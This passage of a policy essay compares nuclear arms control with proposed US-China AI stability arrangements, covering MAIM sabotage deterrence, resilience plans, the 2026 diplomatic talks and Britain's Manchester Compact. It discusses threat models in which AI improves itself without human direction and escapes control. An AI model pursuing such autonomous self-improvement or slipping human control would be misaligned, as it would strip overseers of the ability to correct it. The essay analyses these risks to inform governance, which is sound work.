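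His conclusion that strategic stability has "virtually no practical value" goes too far, because governments can disagree about how much retaliation is enough and still agree that a ten-warhead missile in a vulnerable silo is a bad idea. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2016 that American and Russian strategic thinking differed much more deeply than official documents suggested, but governments can follow the same rule without sharing a philosophy.

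The two countries' later conduct is the best test of whether the agreed criteria influenced them. No treaty in force after 2002 required either country to spread its warheads over more missiles, yet the United States reduced all its land-based missiles to one warhead each, and the average Russian land-based missile came to carry far fewer warheads than in 1991. Other factors also contributed. Limits on total warheads encouraged removing warheads from missiles, and old heavy missiles wore out. Russia also developed a new heavy missile, the Sarmat, for some of the silos that had held the old ones. The two countries converged even less on missile defense.

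## Whether an agreed definition of AI stability could last

By 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over nuclear weapons for two decades, and they knew which missiles worried them most. Governments have only begun to discuss what would count as stability between AI powers. An agreed definition would have to specify which AI capabilities, uses or actions give rival states a reason to attack, sabotage or race. Researchers have proposed several candidates since 2025, but they disagree about basic questions, such as whether a well-protected data center makes conflict more or less likely.

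### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might use it to invent weapons its rivals could not resist, or might lose control of it. Either outcome would endanger its rivals, so they would try to sabotage the project before it succeeded, by secretly degrading the model's training or destroying the computers. A state that expected such sabotage would not try to build superintelligence first.

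Under MAIM, a bid for sole dominance in AI counts as destabilizing. The more specific concern is an "intelligence recursion", which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines as fully autonomous AI research, not research in which AI assists people. The paper also advises states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. The closest nuclear precedent is the ABM Treaty, which kept both countries exposed to retaliation.

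IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from a think tank on AI policy, breaks the argument into three steps:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China will therefore act to sabotage the American project.
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Critics have challenged every step. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and his colleague Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead when they are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, and that most of the leading companies are planning for it. That gives Beijing good reason to worry, but it doesn't show that Beijing is worried. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*,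 reports that by most accounts Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as inventing it. Karl Mueller makes a similar point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND. China might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first and then copy it, in which case it would want to spy on American projects rather than destroy them.

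Mazarr also doubts that either country could carry out the attacks. He argues that without nuclear weapons, neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland, and that neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* develops the point about intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centers are too big and too hot to hide underground, that most laboratories have lax security, and that the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt. The two sides are partly talking about different attacks, since destroying a country's whole AI industry would take hundreds of strikes, while a single well-placed intruder might be enough to disable one project. But if such projects became hard to sabotage, only missile strikes would be left to deter them, which *Against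 racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable.

In a March 2025 RAND commentary, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr objected to the last step. They argued that a state loses about as much by stopping its own program as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well continue and risk an attack. This argument is less convincing if the ban covers only fully autonomous research, because a state that complied would keep the rest of its AI industry. It is much more convincing against a general ban on dominance, since nobody can say how much progress a state would have to give up.

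Deterrence also requires a clear threshold that leaves rivals time to detect and interrupt progress before it is too late, according to *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Suppose spies need 60 days to discover a recursion, leaders need 20 to decide and saboteurs need 10 to act. The threat then works if the recursion takes a year to produce superintelligence, but not if it takes three weeks. Abecassis warns that a recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections run from months to years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier thresholds.

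They also deny that deterrence needs precise thresholds. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable", but these work because courts decide what they mean. The United States and the Soviet Union had no court to interpret "appropriate relationship", and the states in a MAIM standoff would have none to interpret "dominance".

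### Resilience instead of sabotage

Most of the RAND proposals would make AI projects harder to attack. Under Mazarr's, called "Resilient Equilibrium", Washington and Beijing would formally promise not to strike each other's AI programs, watch each other closely and try not to fall decisively behind. Each would also disperse and protect its computers and prepare its society for AI-assisted attacks. Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many uneven steps, so no single step would bring total victory. Sudden recursive self-improvement would undermine that assumption, although the plan's protections would still help.

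Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, assume less about the pace of AI progress. They consider the main danger to be a race driven by the expectation that whoever first reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks, will gain a lasting and overwhelming advantage. They would have the United States prepare to survive whatever course the race takes by making its AI industry resilient and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without limiting progress.

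These plans and MAIM imply different judgments of the same building. In Mazarr's view, a state contributes to stability by putting its main AI project in a fortified, well-guarded complex, because an attack becomes less tempting. Under MAIM, the same complex may be the clearest sign of a bid for dominance. Mueller acknowledges in his chapter of the 2025 collection that a state cannot maximize both the protection that deters attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival.

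Two other contributors to Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, disagree about speed. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is destabilizing because it makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. A treaty clause that slowed development would remove the danger Brundage sees but prolong the period Kreps considers most dangerous. The two countries may not have to race at all. A study described by RAND compares their choice to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates for fear that the other will, but allows that they might decide the risks of haste outweigh the benefits of being first.

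Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, give up on limiting AI itself and instead propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies. The cartel would keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance by requiring special hardware or digital watermarks. They consider a military system destabilizing if outsiders cannot tell it from a commercial one. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing access to rich markets. But states would have to mark even their most secret systems, which would also be the easiest to leave unmarked.

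### What governments have discussed

Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. They may well be right, but the risk of exposing these also gives China a reason to say little in the talks.

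Chinese and US delegations met in September during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) noted that Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed later that month to discuss AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a communication channel.

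Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) describes the channel as one for emergencies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its models. But neither government has announced who would answer such a warning or what would happen next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On November 10, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the two sides had heard each other's views at a technical level and had nothing to announce, according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Nine days later, after the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good, Reuters reported. He did not say what the guardrails would prevent.

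Britain has been more specific. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to conclude during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) identifies the tipping point as AI that improves itself without human direction. It lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
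- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham and the proponents of MAIM single out nearly the same activity, but for partly different reasons. Burnham worries that nobody will remain in control of self-improving AI, a danger that is the same whoever builds it. Under MAIM, states also fear that a rival will keep control of it. Two governments could sign a ban on autonomous research for these different reasons, then disagree as soon as one claimed to have made such research safe.

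The guardrail about human control also requires something nobody can yet guarantee. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Britain cannot offer its own legislation as a model because it is putting the international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Krasodomski (2026) says in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the United States and China must take part.

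| Proposal | What it counts as destabilizing | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | A bid for AI dominance; fully autonomous AI research | How much human involvement makes research acceptable; which response fits which act |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Threats to attack AI programs; falling decisively behind | How large a lead is decisive |
| AGI Rideout | A race for an expected first-mover advantage; fragile AI infrastructure | How much resilience is enough |
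| AI cartel | Military AI that looks civilian | The distinguishing marks and who enforces them |
| US-Chinese talks | Serious incidents involving AI models | Which incidents require a warning, and what follows |
| Manchester Compact | AI that improves itself without human direction | What counts as human control |

### The commitment problem

Even a perfectly clear definition might not last if power is shifting. Suppose a state holds 50 of 100 units of advantage and expects to fall to 30 as its rival's AI improves. Acting now would prevent that decline but use up some of the state's advantage. If it would lose 15 units by acting, it would keep 35, which is more than 30, so it acts and the agreement fails. If it would lose 25, it would keep only 25, so it waits. In general, the state acts whenever it would lose less by acting than by waiting, which here means less than 20 units.

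An attack would leave the rival with 50 units at most, so both sides would do better with a settlement that gave the declining state 40 and the rival 60. But the rival expects to become strong enough to take 70, and nothing would then make it keep a promise to stop at 60. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon, who also contributed to the RAND collection, did much to establish it as an explanation for war.

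An agreement can help if it changes the numbers. If it slowed the rival's rise so that the declining state fell only to 40, the declining state would lose 10, less than the cost of 15. Protecting the rival's computers would raise the cost. The rival could also hand over something worth more than 5 units that it cannot take back, such as technical knowledge.

The example assumes the state is certain that it will decline and that an attack would work. If it is unsure of either, the expected benefit of attacking is 20 units multiplied by the probability of decline and the probability that the attack works. The table compares an open attack, which loses the state 15 units, with covert sabotage, which loses it 2.

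| Chance the decline is real | Chance the attack works | Expected benefit | Open attack, cost 15 | Sabotage, cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 20 | Acts | Acts |
| 90% | 90% | 16.2 | Acts | Acts |
| 80% | 80% | 12.8 | Waits | Acts |
| 40% | 30% | 2.4 | Waits | Acts |
| 30% | 30% | 1.8 | Waits | Waits |

An expensive war makes sense only to a state that is nearly certain on both counts, but sabotage that takes few resources makes sense even on a weak suspicion. Mueller likewise argues, without using numbers, that a small chance of success is enough to make an attack tempting when it takes almost no resources. To discourage such attacks, he wants states to get better at identifying attackers, since a saboteur who expects to be identified must also consider retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja instead want potential builders of superintelligence to fear sabotage. Their approach does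 not depend on identifying the attacker, because MAIM works by stopping the project, whoever sabotages it.

The example also leaves out how beliefs form. Mueller recommends that the leading state avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its power, because exaggeration raises a rival's estimate of its own decline. He concedes that the American government has little influence over such claims compared with companies that want to attract investment.

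The total may not be fixed at 100, either. New medicines could leave both countries better off, and an uncontrollable AI could leave both much worse off. Fearon also questions how useful the units would be. An economic lead did not allow the United States to overthrow the government of North Korea, whose nuclear weapons protect it, and he expects a lead in AI to be no more useful against a nuclear power. If he is right, falling from 50 to 30 would be humiliating but survivable, and much less worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a third state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

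The missile defense dispute was a version of the same problem, since Moscow wanted a guarantee about future interceptors that Washington would not give. Russia did not attack, because war with the United States would have been suicidal, but it kept more missiles and developed new ones. If AI rivals also have nuclear weapons, a failed agreement is more likely to lead to racing and sabotage than to open war.

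### Which terms would stretch first

In the nuclear case, each government abandoned the agreed criteria that restricted its own forces, and the vaguest clause caused the longest dispute. If AI powers behave similarly, the leading state will interpret a term narrowly enough to exclude what it is building, and the state behind will interpret it broadly enough to include it. These predictions rest on one precedent, but they help show where an agreed definition would be weak.

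| Term | How the leading state might stretch it | How the trailing state might stretch it | Nuclear parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous research | Keep a few people in charge on paper | Include any heavy use of AI in research | Disputes over which defenses counted as "strategic" |
| Defensive uses | Exempt everything that protects a network or territory | Include any protection that makes an attack safer | The "appropriate relationship" of offense and defense |
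| Cyber capability | Call its own tools defensive or necessary for enforcement | Treat the same tools as preparation for attack | Conventional weapons that could destroy nuclear forces |
| Compute | Keep within the limit while improving its methods | Demand that the limit cover methods and chip exports too | Equal warhead totals for very different forces |

Agreement on the meaning of "autonomous research" would probably break down first. A laboratory might have AI propose and run a thousand experiments a day while an employee approves them in batches. Its owner could truthfully say that a human is in charge, but a rival could point out that the employee does not understand most of what he approves. As the leader in frontier models, the United States would have more reason than China to accept the owner's description, though China might do the same if it took the lead.

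The companion idea of a "bid for dominance" is more likely to expand. China could argue that American restrictions on selling it advanced chips are part of such a bid because they are meant to keep it behind. That argument would have some merit, since a lead in chips may become a lead in AI capability. But the term could then expand to cover trade and technology policy in general, as Russia expanded "strategic stability" to cover alliances.

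Defensive uses would come soon after. AI that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in an enemy's. Fearon describes a harder case, in which one side could both remove every hostile intruder from its own networks and disable the other's military communications. The first ability alone is protective, but the two together might make a conventional attack much safer for the side that had them. The dispute over interceptors involves the same difficulty.

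A treaty that included MAIM could not ban offensive cyber capability outright, because states would need it to disable forbidden projects. Intelligence services on every side would be the first to stretch this allowance. Hendrycks and Khoja note that spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it are already part of these agencies' job. The target could not easily tell whether an intruder was there to enforce the treaty or to steal a model.

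A definition based on compute, the amount of computing used to train or run a model, would last longest because compute depends on physical chips. It might also be the first to become irrelevant. A limit on compute constrains the state with more chips and favors the one that can do more with each chip.

### Thresholds, terms and revision

A measurable threshold prevents some arguments, but in AI it can quickly stop reflecting what matters. Suppose a treaty caps the computing used to train a model, and every year better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability. After four years, a model trained at the cap could do what would have required 16 times the cap when the treaty began. The United States and Russia took almost four years to settle the test speed that separated theater defenses from strategic ones, but the missiles did not change much in that time.

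The treaty could halve the cap every year to compensate, but that would work only if methods improved twofold each year, as forecast. If they improved threefold, the permitted ability would still grow about fivefold in four years. Testing what a model can do would avoid this problem, but it would cover only the models that developers submitted, and a state might not want its rival to see the results.

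A short duration with the option to renew is better suited to uncertainty. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos found that states tend to limit the duration of agreements when they are unsure how the benefits will turn out. This lets them learn and then renegotiate. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970 for 25 years, and its members made it permanent in 1995 after seeing how it worked.

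If the declining state in the example above loses 5 units a year, it will lose 10 under a two-year agreement before it can ask for better terms, which is less than the 15 it would lose by acting. But a government that looks further ahead will count the full 20 from the start, unless it expects the renewal to compensate it. By the time of renewal, its rival will also be stronger and have less reason to be generous. A hostile government would have to decide before each expiry date whether it was still worth waiting. Very short terms would force that decision often, and very long ones would leave obsolete rules in force. A term of about two years, with talks beginning well before the end, seems a sensible compromise, although nothing in the nuclear record tests a period that short.

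How well scheduled revision works depends mostly on what happens when the parties fail to agree. The ABM Treaty provided for a review every five years, but its old rules continued unless both sides agreed to change them, and the United States eventually withdrew. New START ended on a fixed date, and no limits remained because the parties had not agreed on anything new. The parties could also let some rules change without a new treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a large majority of members can tighten existing controls for everyone. Two rivals cannot outvote each other, so they would have to agree in advance on an automatic adjustment, such as the falling cap, that applied unless both wanted something else, though a state hurt by the adjustment could still withdraw.

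A standing technical body could keep definitions up to date and settle questions of fact, such as how much computing a data center used or whether a model had designed its own experiments. It could not decide how much autonomy was too much, because that depends on how much risk each government will accept. New START's consultative commission could likewise discuss a new kind of weapon but had no way to settle a disagreement about it. A better design would at least require the owner of a disputed system to pause deployment for a fixed period while the body examined it.

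Britain has offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which could be a starting point for such a body. Beijing is unlikely to trust a British institute to judge a Chinese laboratory, so a joint staff would probably be necessary. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing is less ambitious but may last longer. Russia continued to notify the United States of missile launches after it suspended New START, because the warnings were still useful to both countries even though they no longer agreed on stability. An AI channel could survive a political quarrel for the same reason, if the two sides first decide what to report.

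### Where the nuclear analogy fails

These remedies come from nuclear arms control, where forces change more slowly. Russia's newest missile submarines took about eight years each to build, so negotiators had time to argue about forces that did not exist yet. An AI developer can change what a model does without building anything that a satellite could see. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM would need to last only for some years, until states could move to a more verifiable arrangement. A definition that held for five years might therefore be a success, although nuclear arms control negotiations could take nearly that long.

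AI is also harder to count than a missile. A missile carries a fixed number of warheads unless someone modifies it, and an inspector can examine it without learning how the owner's banks or factories operate. A trained model, by contrast, is software that its owner can copy. Vaynman and Volpe argue that verifying limits on it would mean disclosing algorithms, training data and how a country uses the model, all of which matter to its economy as well as its armed forces. They call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control and reject the idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors learn little about a country's conventional forces from visiting its power plants.

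They are most persuasive about software. Hendrycks and Khoja want devices that verify where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centers. Both could reveal whether a large training project was under way without exposing everything about the model. Neither could show what a company had discovered about training models more efficiently, so states could again verify only the part of the agreement about computing.

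The owners of the technology are mostly companies. During the Cold War, contractors built missiles, but governments owned them and decided how many to deploy. Before announcing his plan, Burnham asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research, according to the Prime Minister's Office. An American president who accepted a limit on autonomous research would have to enforce it against firms that compete with one another as well as with China. Mueller expects such firms to resist even protective measures that slow them down. But governments can regulate companies, and a domestic law with penalties might constrain a laboratory more than any treaty has constrained a superpower.

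The most serious difference is that AI has no clear counterpart to second-strike capability. Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence held because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, while MAIM requires each side to leave its AI project vulnerable to a first strike. In nuclear theory, weapons should survive an attack and cities should remain exposed. A large data center is partly like both, because it supports a country's military research and its civilian economy. Protecting it may reassure its owner but alarm other countries. A state that lost its data centers could not use them to retaliate. Even if copies of its models survived, it would need new chips to run them.

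Its nuclear weapons would survive, however, and Fearon thinks they would still deter conquest. Even a very capable AI would have to coordinate thousands of uncertain steps to disarm a well-prepared opponent, in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. The opponent could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or deliver weapons by routes that missile defenses do not cover. This argument depends more on missing information and the inability to rehearse than on what AI could do in 2025, so later progress weakens it less than one might expect. Brundage's warning still applies, because a government might strike if it believed, even mistakenly, that its deterrent was about to fail.

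Rivals would not need a new definition for this part of the problem. They could apply the narrow one and ask whether a particular use of AI makes nuclear forces easier to find, their command systems easier to penetrate or surviving missiles easier to stop. States can also reduce these dangers without an agreement, as the United States did when it put missiles on submarines. Fearon suggests isolating nuclear command systems much more rigorously and combining encryption with printed tables of random codes, which an intruder in a computer network could not read.
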